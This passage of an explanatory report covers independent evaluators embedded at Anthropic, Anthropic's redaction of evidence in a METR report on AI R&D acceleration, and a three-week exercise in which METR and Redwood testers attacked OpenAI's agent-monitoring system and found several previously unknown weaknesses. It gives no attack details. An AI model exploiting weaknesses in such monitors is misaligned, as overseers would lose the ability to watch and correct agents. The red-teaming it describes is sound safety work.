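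Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. The two arrangements differ considerably. Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank cannot choose or remove its examiner, who works for an authority that can order changes.

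Deep access also brings a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic withholds its model designs from the embedded team, partly because evaluators may also work for competitors. The team also must not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

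In its report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it is not a test of their terms. However, if the embedded team's reports lose as much evidence to redaction, the right to publish without approval will be less useful than it seems.

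OpenAI has publicly delivered less. When Anthropic's evaluators started work, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise. OpenAI let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring agents, and METR published the results on 22 October, including several previously unknown weaknesses. The exercise lasted longer than the whole Hugging Face inquiry, but it covered only one system, and the two testers had no ongoing role inside the company.
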